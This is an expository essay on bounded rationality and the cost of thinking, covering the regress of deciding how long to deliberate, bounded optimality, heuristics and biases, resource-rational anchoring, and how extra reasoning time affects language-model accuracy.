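Some newer measures of information include a time limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) considers an observer who looks for the shortest total description of some data, using only programs that finish within a set number of steps. The total counts both the program and whatever it leaves unexplained. The length of the program measures the structure this observer can find, and the unexplained part counts as random. A well-encrypted message can therefore look random to an observer with little time, even though a simple program produced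 it. The time limit brings this measure closer to the amount of computation used, but the measure describes what an observer can learn from data rather than how much computation a decision requires.

### Reasoning time in language models

The same trade-off applies to language models, and researchers can measure it by varying how much computation a model uses. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and each token (a small piece of text) takes more computing time. Users can let a model reason for longer, or have it answer the same question several times and take the most common answer.

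If a model is right on 70% of its attempts at a yes-or-no question, and its errors are independent, the first table applies, and taking the majority answer from seven attempts raises its accuracy to 87.4%. Voting reduces random error but reinforces systematic error, so it lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right on 40% of attempts, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%. Suppose the model gets half the questions in a test right 90% of the time and the other half right 40% of the time. Its score rises from 65% with one attempt to 66.2% with three, then falls to 64.4% with seven and approaches 50% as the number of attempts grows.

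Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned longer. The researchers then designed five main tasks to find conditions where longer reasoning does harm, and some models became less accurate on them. They counted a drop in accuracy only if it exceeded 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Longer reasoning caused little decline on tasks where larger models were already known to do worse, so the two problems probably have different causes.

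Because the researchers built the tasks to reveal failures, the results do not show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use, and they concern models from 2025. But they conflict with the assumption, behind most calculations of the value of computation, that a further step of thought cannot lower the expected value of a choice, leaving aside the time and effort it takes. This is true of an agent who weighs her evidence correctly, because she changes her mind only when the new result justifies it. A model whose accuracy falls as it reasons is abandoning right answers more often than it corrects wrong ones, so it would do better to stop even if computation took no time or effort.

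*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes applying the value of computation to a model's reasoning, so that the model stops when no further step is worth the time or energy it would take. A simpler approach is to penalize unnecessary reasoning during training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested this on models that answer questions about sound recordings. Before special training, the model's accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, its accuracy fluctuated and longer reasoning did not clearly help.

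The researchers then rewarded the reasoning process as well, and accuracy rose steadily with the length of the reasoning to a peak of 76.5%. When they also penalized overthinking, the model reached its best accuracy, 77.1%, with a much shorter chain of reasoning of about 35 to 40 tokens, roughly the length of a long sentence.

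## The regress in deciding how much to think

The agent who compares two options by drawing mental samples, losing 2 points for each, nets 68 points if she looks only one step ahead and 79.9 if she waits until one option leads by three. But working out that three is the best lead also takes thought. If that calculation uses up 20 points, she should skip it, because it gains her only 11.9. She can't know the gain, however, until she has done the calculation. She could estimate it first, but then she would have to decide how much effort to put into the estimate.

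In *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), Conlisk writes P for the problem of finding the best act and F(P) for the problem of deciding how much to think about P, given that thinking takes time and effort. Solving F(P) also takes thought, which leads to F(F(P)), and so on without end. Savage had noticed this in 1954. He considered treating calculation as an act a person must choose, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

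### The case against optimal thinking

The regress threatens any theory that treats bounded rationality as optimization under constraints, including Stigler's theory of search and the value of computation. The objection has four premises:

1. Agents fall short of perfect rationality because finding the best act takes too much thought.
2. Finding the best way to think about a problem also takes thought, and often more than the problem itself.
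3. A theory that explains imperfect choices by the cost of thinking must count that cost at every level.
4. Counting the cost at one more level can always change the answer.

If all four are true, a theorist who assumes that agents optimize at some level ignores the kind of cost the theory was meant to include. Conlisk asks why someone who cannot solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated.

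The second premise has exceptions. Savage's ticket buyer can see almost at once that computing a remote digit of π is worth at most $9 to her, though computing it might take centuries. The fourth premise is the most disputed.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that if intelligent action always required intelligent planning, the planning would need planning of its own, and so on without end, which he thought absurd. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress can be harmless. Game theorists often assume that all players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever, yet they can define this "common knowledge" without mentioning infinity. Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if every level from some point up leads to the same decision.

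Mongin's example of a harmful regress, adapted from a 1988 paper he wrote with Bernard Walliser, is a firm that sets its output according to the wage. Suppose 100 units are best when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. The best rule at the first level distinguishes the two cases. Mongin assumes that rules with more distinct decisions cost more to apply, so at the second level the firm does better to adopt the rule "always make 100" when the wage is low and "always make 60" when it is high. But this policy also distinguishes two cases, so a simpler policy replaces it at the third level, and the replacements continue without end.

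In this example the firm's method keeps changing from level to level, but it still makes 100 units at a low wage and 60 at a high one, provided that all the one-decision rules cost the same. Mongin says convergence could be judged by the final decisions instead, but finds this less plausible. He acknowledges that his conclusions depend on the assumed costs and that he has offered an argument, not an impossibility theorem.

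The number of levels worth the effort is also limited. The agent with the samples nets 50 points by guessing and can never earn more than 100, so thinking can add at most 50. If every level of thought deducts at least 2 points, more than 25 levels must lose her more than they gain. She therefore has a reason to stop somewhere, but this limit doesn't determine at which level she should stop.

Mongin argues that if people optimize up to the third level of thinking about thinking and no further, they may not be optimizing at all once the time and effort spent on the third level are counted. So an economist who answers the regress by saying that nobody goes beyond the first few levels still has to assume something about the time and effort higher levels would take in order to claim that people optimize.

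### Lipman's complete list

The economist Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tried to show that assuming optimal choice is consistent after all. In his example, a man can take either $100 or a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. If he thinks the two cases equally likely, each option is worth $100 to him on average, and finding out before he chooses would raise his average payoff to $150.

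So his list of options should include the various ways of finding out. Because he may not know how long each would take or whether his computer could manage it, the list should also include ways of investigating that, such as buying a book of algorithms. Lipman asks whether the list can ever be complete, meaning that it includes every way the man could resolve his uncertainty about anything on it.

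In general, the finite levels do not cover every possible procedure. A procedure could investigate one question about acts, then one about ways of choosing acts, then one about ways of choosing those, and never stop. Because it draws on every finite level, it is not on the list at any of them. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the finite ones, then another after that, and continues through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. He proves that the list eventually stops growing.

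The proof needs a limit on how much one computation can reveal, because otherwise each new set of uncertainties would produce a still larger set of computations. The finite levels are enough if every procedure has a bounded number of steps, and each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many of the agent's uncertainties. These stricter limits seem reasonable for a real person with a deadline.

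Lipman assumes that once the list is complete, the agent takes the option he perceives as best. The agent has optimized in Lipman's sense even if that perception is badly wrong. For example, the man might settle for the $100 because he believes that testing a 500-digit number takes centuries, when standard software does it in under a second.

This answers the charge that economists contradict themselves when they model people as making the best use of limited powers. But the economist, not the agent, works through the levels, and the proof shows that a complete list exists without showing how to construct it. Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given, and adds that no procedure on the list can resolve the uncertainty about itself. Conlisk doubts that the end point of such a sequence need describe any problem a decision maker faces. The advice to do whatever seems best doesn't help someone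 decide whether to think for another minute.

### Stopping without proof

Everyone stops deliberating at some point. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), asks what would make stopping rational. Roughly, he argues that an agent may stop once further deliberation is no longer clearly better than taking one of the acts already available, without having to prove that stopping is best.

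This ends the regress after finitely many steps, but an agent can be justified in stopping and still stop too early. The agent who looks one step ahead has no clear reason to draw a second sample, so she stops and forgoes the 11.9 points a better rule would have earned. A doctor who feels sure that a positive test means an 85% chance of cancer has no evident reason to recheck his figure either. Lin's condition depends on what the agent expects from more thought, and that expectation may be biased.

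Another way to end the regress is to rely on habit or fixed rules. The economist Leif Johansen wrote in 1977 that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds", and Conlisk suggests that economists should usually model P and F(P) and ignore the rest, though he says this may be only a compromise of expedience. Mongin agrees that a routine can end the regress, for example one that optimizes up to a certain level and then accepts the result, but he warns that such routines may be grossly inefficient.

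How inefficient a fixed rule is depends on the range of decisions it has to cover. Always drawing five samples works well when the right choice is worth 100 points, but five is too few when it is worth 1,000 and too many when it is worth 10. An agent can adopt such a rule without any regress, but she needs some standard for judging one rule better than another.

### From acts to programs

In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which is perfect rationality, from type II, which maximizes expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian compare these with two other standards, using the example of tournament chess, where a player whose clock runs out loses.

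A type I player makes the best move immediately. A calculatively rational player eventually finds the move that would have been best when it started thinking, but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II player as one that examines whichever positions lead it to the best move it can find within the time limit, though they allow that he may have meant something else. Choosing which positions to examine is a hard problem and uses up some of that time, so type II rationality leads to the regress.

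Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to the program that produces all of an agent's choices. Let *M* be a machine, L<sub>*M*</sub> the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs *l*. Any delay while the program thinks affects what happens, so *V* already includes its cost. Only finitely many programs fit into a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, so at least one of them must play tournament chess as well as any other. Some machine can therefore always meet this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality.

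The sampling problem shows how judging a program differs from judging a decision. Suppose that decisions worth 10, 100 and 1,000 points are equally common, that each sample still takes 2 points off the score, and that working out the best number of samples takes off 50.

| Program | Net at 10 points | Net at 100 | Net at 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the best number each time | −45 | 23.7 | 882.6 | 287.1 |
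| Always draw 5 | −1.6 | 73.7 | 826.9 | 299.7 |
| Always draw 15 | −20.5 | 65.0 | 920.0 | 321.5 |
| Look up the best number in a stored list | 5 | 73.7 | 932.6 | 337.1 |

If the machine has room for the list, the last of these programs is the best. If it can store only one number, the best program always draws 15 samples. Fifteen is wrong for every decision, since the right numbers are 0, 5 and 23, but no other single number does as well on average. An agent running this program never has to decide how long to think, so the regress does not start.

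### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded-optimal programs for a simulated machine that reads zip codes on letters and sorts the letters into bins. The machine has to finish each letter before the next arrives, and if it has no answer by then, it rejects the letter. It can run several recognition programs, and the slower ones are more accurate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a quick recognizer takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, while a slow one takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. If the next letter always arrives after exactly 7 seconds, the machine should run only the slow one. Running the quick one first would leave too little time for it. But if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, the best program runs both:

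- The quick recognizer alone finishes in time for 80% of letters and sorts 48% of all letters correctly.
- The slow one alone finishes for 40% and sorts 36% correctly.
- Running the quick one and then the slow one sorts 54% correctly. The machine uses the quick answer if it is interrupted between 2 and 8 seconds, and the slow answer after that.

Russell and Subramanian proved that a single recognizer is always best when the deadline is known, or when each second spent reduces the result's value by a fixed amount. For uncertain deadlines, they simulated 40 recognizers. There are about a trillion ways to choose a set of these and run them from least to most accurate. But for some common patterns of arrival, the time to find the best sequence grows only with the square of the number of recognizers. At six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7% better than the best single recognizer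 on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

These results depend on a very simple setting, in which the designer knows each recognizer's speed and accuracy, and sorting one letter badly does not affect the next. Nobody has identified the bounded-optimal chess program for an 8-megabyte computer.

Strict bounded optimality is also fragile, because a trivial speed-up could make a different program best. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, for all sufficiently complex problems, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any program does on the original machine. Computer scientists also ignore constant factors when they compare how the running times of two sorting methods grow.

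Under the looser standard, a designer can build a program that works under any deadline by running programs built for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. Whenever someone interrupts the machine after the first second, it has finished a program built for at least a quarter of the elapsed time. A machine four times faster would make up for the lost time.

### Has the regress only moved?

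A critic can reply that someone still has to find the best program, and that finding the best chess program is far harder than finding a good move. The formula for bounded optimality leaves out the time and computation this search takes. A designer who tried to include them would have to decide how long to search, then how long to spend deciding that, and would face the same regress as the agent.

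The reply is correct about designers, but it does not show that bounded optimality is incoherent. A program can be the best one for its machine whether or not anyone knows it, just as a route can be the shortest before the salesman finds it. The designer is also in a better position than an agent who must decide under time pressure, because she searches once and the program may run many times. In the sampling example, replacing "always draw 5" with the stored list gains about 37 points per decision, so a designer who gives up 10,000 points to find the list recovers them after 268 decisions. Her program may be less than optimal because she stops her own search too early or too late, but the standard can still be met.

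Natural selection designs without deliberating, so there is no question of how long it should think. But it is not guaranteed to reach the best program, and the programs it favors suit past environments, which may differ from the present one. Lipman notes that economic models based on evolution still need assumptions about how agents behave.

Learning by trial and error has similar limits. Conlisk considers whether people might gradually learn to think for the optimal length of time, and concludes that this would depend on delicate conditions. They would need a long series of problems in which thinking continues to take effort and the best amount of thinking stays the same, and they would have to converge on that amount. Sorting mail meets these conditions fairly well, but choosing a career does not.

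Russell and Subramanian prove that, for machines like the mail sorter, learning can produce a program close to the bounded-optimal one. For example, if the learned recognizers are within 2 percentage points of the best of their kind, and the estimates of their accuracy are off by at most 1 point, the resulting program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most 4 points. The guarantee holds with high probability given enough training examples, but it assumes that the designer already knows the running times and the pattern of arrivals.

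The regress is hardest to escape when an agent designs her own rule for how long to reconsider decisions, because choosing the rule takes some of the time and attention it is supposed to save. She can adopt a rule that others have tested, or stop when she sees no clear reason to continue, but she usually cannot make sure beforehand that she is stopping at the best point.

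## When a departure from the ideal is a mistake

An agent who sets aside time to reconsider her beliefs and choices must still decide what to correct, because she departs from perfect rationality in more ways than she could ever fix. Some of these departures may not be faults, since it seems unfair to blame a finite agent for failing to do the impossible.

### Does an unreachable ideal bind anyone?

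The principle that "ought implies can" suggests that it does not:

1. If an agent ought to do something, she can do it.
2. No finite agent with many beliefs can be perfectly rational.
3. So it is false that such an agent ought to be perfectly rational.

Intractable and uncomputable problems support the second premise, so philosophers mostly argue about the first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first premise with a man pinned to the ground by a ten-ton truck. A bystander who cannot lift the truck has no duty to lift it, though she may have a duty to phone for help. In 1982 the philosopher Paul Thagard applied the same idea to reasoning. He objected to any principle that demands more than "the general psychological abilities of human beings" allow.

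Richard Feldman and Earl Conee replied in 1985 that some standards apply to people who cannot meet them. If a mother has strong evidence that her son committed a crime but finds it too painful to weigh, belief in his guilt is still the attitude her evidence supports. Feldman and Conee also pointed out that a teacher may set a standard for an A that most students cannot reach. This example is weaker because some students can reach that standard, and one that no student could ever reach would be absurd.

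People can use a standard to evaluate something without requiring anyone to meet it. If a doctor holds 138 beliefs that contradict one another, at least one of them is false, whether or not she could have discovered this. Her beliefs have a defect, but nobody needs to blame her for it. However, this evaluation does not determine what she should do next.

*Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (Thorstad, 2023) leans towards a stronger view, that there is only one kind of rationality and it depends on an agent's limits. Thorstad compares thinking with physical action. It can be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who could walk that far, because walking takes time and energy. Nobody thinks we need a second kind of rational action for people with unlimited strength, and Thorstad doesn't think we need a second kind of rational thought for people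 with unlimited minds either.

The argument also depends on what "can" means. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can still dial it, in the sense that her fingers can make the movements, but she will open the safe only by luck. The travelling salesman can drive the shortest route in the same sense. Someone who uses "can" only in this sense could insist that he ought to drive it, but the advice would be useless to him.

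### Coming closer

Perhaps finite agents should approximate the ideal. An adult who checks many of her beliefs for consistency seems more rational than a child who checks few, though neither can check them all. This advice assumes that each step towards the ideal is an improvement.

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that this assumption can fail. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the other conditions may make things worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best, and it also arises for individual decisions. Suppose a doctor in the screening case makes two mistakes. She thinks a woman who tests positive has an 85% chance of being ill, when the true figure is 9.2%, and she thinks the side effects for a healthy woman are thirty times as bad as they are.

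| Mistakes she corrects | Expected utility of treatment, by her figures | Her decision | Actual result per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.5 | Do not treat | 0 |
| Side effects only | +41 | Treat | −4.5 |
| Probability only | about −268 | Do not treat | 0 |
| Both | −4.5 | Do not treat | 0 |

Her two mistakes happen to cancel out, so correcting only her view of the side effects would make her decisions worse, even though her beliefs would be more accurate.

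Making beliefs consistent can also do harm. The doctor described earlier believes that an infection is viral or bacterial, that it is not viral, and that it is not bacterial. If the infection is viral, only one of these beliefs is false. She could restore consistency by deciding that it is bacterial, but then she would have two false beliefs and might prescribe antibiotics that cannot help.

There is sometimes a better way to become consistent. The person with a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain can lower both by 0.025. This change brings her slightly closer to the truth whether or not it rains, if we measure her distance from the truth by the sum of her squared errors. If she instead takes the whole 0.05 off her credence in rain, she ends up further from the truth if it rains.

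These examples do not count against approximating perfect rationality if we judge the approximation by its overall result. A change that raises an agent's expected utility is an improvement by that measure, even if it leaves her less consistent. But she can know what perfect rationality requires without knowing which single change would raise her expected utility.

Someone who makes 300 decisions in a week, with two options each time, has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible plans, which is too many to compare. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that she start with a plan that is good enough and keep looking for small changes that make the whole plan better. For example, she might notice that the bank will close before she finishes shopping, and decide to go to the bank first. This method can still miss improvements that require several changes at once.

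### What a finite mind can leave undone

Cherniak, who calculated how long it would take to check beliefs with a truth table, proposed a weaker standard called minimal rationality. A minimally rational agent does some, but not necessarily all, of the things that seem appropriate given her beliefs and desires. If her beliefs are inconsistent, she sometimes removes some of the inconsistencies. Cherniak argued that people often have better uses for their time than keeping their beliefs perfectly consistent.

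Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett questioned whether we can make sense of inconsistent beliefs at all. If someone believes that one thing implies another, accepts the first and denies the second, it is hard to say how they think the world is. Cherniak replied that we can still understand people who fall short of the ideal, as long as they are rational enough. Anthony Appiah worried instead that Cherniak's standard might be too weak, because a person who removed a few inconsistencies every Tuesday and ignored them for the rest of the week would satisfy it.

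Cherniak also tried to work out which inferences are feasible for people, given how human memory works, so that he could require more of people when an inference is easy. This makes the standard stricter, but people's memories differ. If one woman could easily draw a conclusion that most people would miss, it is unclear whether she is irrational if she fails to draw it, or whether drawing it would be good but not required.

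In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek develops Cherniak's idea that a minimally rational person generally sees the direct consequences of her beliefs and avoids blatant inconsistencies. Someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped also believes that tigers are striped, but someone who believes that a box holds 13 cartons of a dozen eggs may not believe that it holds 156 eggs, because he may not have done the multiplication. Hoek suggests that a direct consequence takes no effort to see. If it took even a little, a long chain of easy steps could lead to a remote conclusion, and minimal rationality would amount to logical omniscience.

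Missing an inference can also lead to inconsistency. In one of Hoek's examples, Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is on Wednesday, but he has not put the two together. When he wonders whether he is free on Wednesday, he finds nothing in his diary and concludes that he is. Hoek treats beliefs as answers to questions, and a person can miss an inference by not identifying the right question to ask. Joe could have avoided his mistake by asking what day Sarah's party was. He needs to check this before accepting another invitation for Wednesday, but he doesn't need to compare his belief about the party with everything else he believes.

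Some consequences of a person's beliefs are not worth inferring, even when they are easy to infer. In his 1986 book *Change in View*, Harman advised people not to clutter their minds with trivialities. Anyone who believes that it is raining could infer that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless similar conclusions. Storing them would use up memory for no benefit. Harman also allowed that a person who discovers a contradiction in their beliefs, but lacks the time or knowledge to resolve it, may keep the conflicting beliefs for now and try not to exploit the conflict.

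### A good method with a bad result

A sensible method can produce a choice that its user would not defend. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) imagines a woman who needs a hotel room for a conference. She looks at rooms one at a time and takes the first that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This method, called satisficing, usually finds her a decent room with little effort. But suppose she turns down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably want to change her booking.

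Her method seems rational but her choice does not, a conflict Thorstad calls the problem of rational irrationality. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad also discusses a second paradox, the regress of decisions about how to decide, and looks for one solution to both.

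One option is to follow Simon's idea of procedural rationality and call the woman's booking rational after all, because she deliberated appropriately. Thorstad objects that this hides real mistakes, such as the common wrong answer to a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

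According to Thorstad, there is good evidence that people who give the wrong answer are aware that they might be wrong. They may still have good reason not to check, because checking every quick answer would be wasteful. Suppose that one quick answer in 20 is wrong, that a wrong answer loses 10 points, and that a check takes 1 point and always finds the mistake. Checking every answer would save an average of half a point per answer but use a full point each time. A sensible policy therefore lets some mistakes through, at least when a wrong answer loses fewer than 20 points. But "10 cents" is still a mistake, even if the policy that led to it is sensible.

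A different solution is to lower the standard for acts. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that an act is right if it is good enough. This view fits the hotel booking, but it also allows a woman to refuse a higher price for her house even when accepting it would involve no extra delay or risk. Thorstad adds that people often withdraw their errors once they see them, and few would defend "10 cents" as a satisfactory answer.

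Thorstad's own solution, which he calls level separation, is to judge the act, the method of deciding and the choice of method separately. Each is rational if it is at least as good as the alternatives at its own level. The hotel booking can then be irrational even though the checklist was rational, without contradiction, because the two judgments are about different things. Since the levels also pose separate problems in the regress, an agent can act rationally without first solving an endless series of higher problems, and at some level the rational answer may be not to deliberate. This removes the paradox but leaves open how long the woman should spend looking at hotels.

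Level separation means that correcting one's own wrong answer does not always require a new method. The woman should change her booking if she still can, but she has no reason to give up her checklist unless it often makes her miss good rooms.

Thorstad describes a mother who borrows too much because she is busy working out how to feed her children and keep the lights on. She cannot repay the loan, and her family is evicted. He judges the loan irrational but thinks she used her limited attention rationally, and he argues that the second judgment usually deserves at least as much emphasis. If he is right, relieving the pressure on her may do more good than telling her to be careful.

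Critics might say that Thorstad's standard for acts is too demanding. Under it, an act is irrational if a better one was available, even if no practical method would have found the better one. This is like blaming someone for not opening a safe when they don't know the combination. His standard may only be a way to evaluate acts, while the advice an agent can follow is about which methods to use.

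### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman studied heuristics by looking for the errors they cause. In an experiment they published in 1983, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second.

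Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. If 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each answer matched Linda's description, a heuristic they called representativeness.

Gigerenzer objected that many participants may not have taken "probable" in its mathematical sense. In everyday English, a probable story can be one that fits the facts well, and the feminist bank teller fits better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Klaus Fiedler asked which answer was more frequent, the share who made the error fell from 77% to 27%. But the new wording may also have made the problem easier, as counting women does in the screening case, so the fall does not prove that people had taken "probable"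 in a different sense.

Asking people to bet would avoid the ambiguity of the word "probable". A ticket that pays if Linda is a bank teller pays out whenever a ticket that pays if she is a feminist bank teller does. Anyone who would pay more for the second ticket is making a mistake, however they interpret the word.

Gigerenzer also argues that a heuristic should be judged by how well it works in the environment where people use it, rather than by whether it follows the rules of probability. He calls this standard ecological rationality. For example, someone who recognizes only one of the two players in a tennis match can predict that this player will win. Among people who knew a little about tennis, this rule picked the winner in about 70% of Wimbledon matches. A baseball player can catch a high ball by running at a speed that makes the ball appear to rise steadily, without calculating its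 path.

A heuristic can stop working when circumstances change. If the famous player hurts her ankle in the first set, recognition is no longer a good guide, and someone who keeps relying on it makes an avoidable mistake. But watching for such exceptions takes some of the effort the heuristic was supposed to save.

### How a bias can reduce error

A biased method can even be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose a woman wants to estimate the average length of her new commute. Before her first trip, she guesses 30 minutes. The actual average is 33 minutes, and single trips have a variance of 36, so they typically differ from the average by about six minutes.

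She could make four trips and take their average. This estimate has no bias, because it would equal 33 on average if she repeated the process many times. Its variance is 36/4, or 9. Or she could start at 30 and move two thirds of the way towards the average of her four trips. This estimate varies less, with a variance of 9 × (2/3)<sup>2</sup> = 4, but it is too low by one minute on average.

If she uses an estimate $\hat{x}$ to predict the length $y$ of her next trip, and $\mu$ is the true average, the mean squared error is

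$$E\big[(\hat{x}-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{(E[\hat{x}]-\mu)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(\hat{x})}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(y)}_{\text{noise}}$$

The formula comes from splitting the error into the method's bias, this estimate's random deviation from its usual value, and the next trip's random deviation from the true average. The two deviations are independent and average zero, so the cross terms vanish when she squares the sum and takes the mean. The noise is 36 for both methods, because neither can predict traffic on the next trip. The unbiased method has a total error of 0 + 9 + 36 = 45, and the biased one has 1 + 4 + 36 = 41.

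The advantage depends on how good her first guess was and how many trips she has made. Leaving out the noise, the errors are:

| True average | Trips | Error of the unbiased method | Error of the biased method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 minutes | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 42 minutes | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| 33 minutes | 36 | 1 | 1.4 |

The bias helps when she has little evidence and her guess is fairly close, but it hurts when the guess is far off or when she has so much evidence that she no longer needs it.

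Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used the bias–variance formula to argue that a mind can do better with a collection of specialized, biased heuristics. One of these is take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person uses only the most reliable clue that distinguishes them, such as whether each has a professional football team. In computer simulations, take-the-best predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method, especially when there were few examples to learn from. Nick Chater and colleagues later found that some machine-learning methods did just as well. Someone must also rank the clues before take-the-best can be used, and counting the clues it uses leaves out that work.

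The formula applies to squared error, and other measures can give a different result. Suppose the woman only wants to know whether her average commute is longer than 32.5 minutes. If her estimates follow a bell curve, the unbiased method gives the right answer about 57% of the time and the biased one only 40%. Reducing the variance of the biased method would make it right even less often, because its estimates would cluster more tightly on the wrong side of 32.5 minutes.

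A statistically biased method need not depart from perfect rationality, either. If the woman's prior for the average is a bell curve centered on 30 minutes with a variance of 18, conditionalizing moves her estimate exactly two thirds of the way from 30 minutes to the average of her four trips. A perfectly rational agent with this prior would therefore use the biased method.

### Anchoring as a use of limited time

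The woman had a reason to start from 30 minutes, but people also start from numbers that have nothing to do with the question. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from a number, called an anchor, and adjust it too little.

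Someone with limited time may be right to adjust a first guess less than accuracy requires. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, modelled estimation as a series of small random changes to a first guess, the anchor. After enough changes, the guesses follow the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Reasonably accurate decisions are possible well before that point, so an agent whose time is valuable may do best to stop while her estimate is still biased towards the anchor.

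As a simplified example, suppose an anchor is 20 units too low, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and each unit of error loses one point.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total loss at 2 points per adjustment | Total loss at 4 points per adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.25 | 17.25 |

The agent should stop after three adjustments in the first case and after two in the second, where time is worth more. Her estimate is still too low in both cases, and it is lower in the second.

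*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested this prediction by asking people to predict when a passenger would get on a bus. Participants saw when the bus had left on ten earlier days and when the passenger had arrived at the stop. Each person did the task under four sets of rules, which combined a penalty of either 0 or 30 points per second taken with a penalty of either 0 or 10 points per unit of error. The researchers recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task.

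On average, people adjusted their predictions about 41% of the way from an apparent anchor to the correct answer. How far they adjusted depended on the rules:

| | No penalty for errors | Penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for time | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Penalty for time | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Both penalties changed behavior in the direction the theory predicts. A second experiment, in which the researchers provided the anchors, found the same two effects.

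The 41% figure is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks. Lieder and colleagues calculated it from how steeply people's predictions rose with the actual departure times. Those times are partly random, so even a perfectly rational predictor would miss some of the variation and appear to adjust too little. The differences between the four conditions are better evidence because the same people took part in all of them, but careless answers when errors did not matter could produce a similar pattern. The results are clearer evidence that people respond sensibly to incentives than that they adjust by the best amount.

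According to Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, earlier studies found that time pressure and alcohol make people adjust less from an anchor. Paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring when they come up with the anchor themselves, as when Americans estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, often by starting from 212°F and adjusting downwards. When an experimenter supplied the anchor, payment usually made no difference, which seemed to count against the idea that people stop adjusting to save effort. However, Joseph Simmons and colleagues found in 2010 that motivation increases adjustment from either kind of anchor, but only if people know which way to adjust.

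### Can the effort of thinking excuse anything?

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, extend this approach from anchoring to human cognition in general, which they try to understand as the best use of limited computing resources. Critics can object that such a theory might justify any behavior. In the anchoring example, stopping after three adjustments is best if each one takes between 1.25 and 2.5 points of effort, and making no adjustment is best if each takes more than 10. Since every number of adjustments is optimal at some level of effort, a researcher who chooses the level after watching people can always conclude that they were rational.

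She can answer the objection by fixing the level of effort first and then making a prediction that could fail. If she infers from three adjustments that each one takes 2 points of effort, she must predict that people will stop after two adjustments when she deducts 2 more points for each. The bus experiment partly did this, because the researchers set the penalties and predicted the direction of the changes. A stricter test would measure how much effort a person finds worthwhile in one task and use this to predict how far that person adjusts in another. It would count against the theory if people who knew which way to adjust did no more work when the stakes rose.

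A defender of bounded rationality also needs to say which limits count as excuses. The philosopher Jennifer Carr pointed out in 2022 that theories of bounded rationality usually excuse people for a limited memory or a slow mind. They do not excuse people for overrating their driving or for being too sure they are right in an argument with a spouse. She argued that no principled line separates the two groups.

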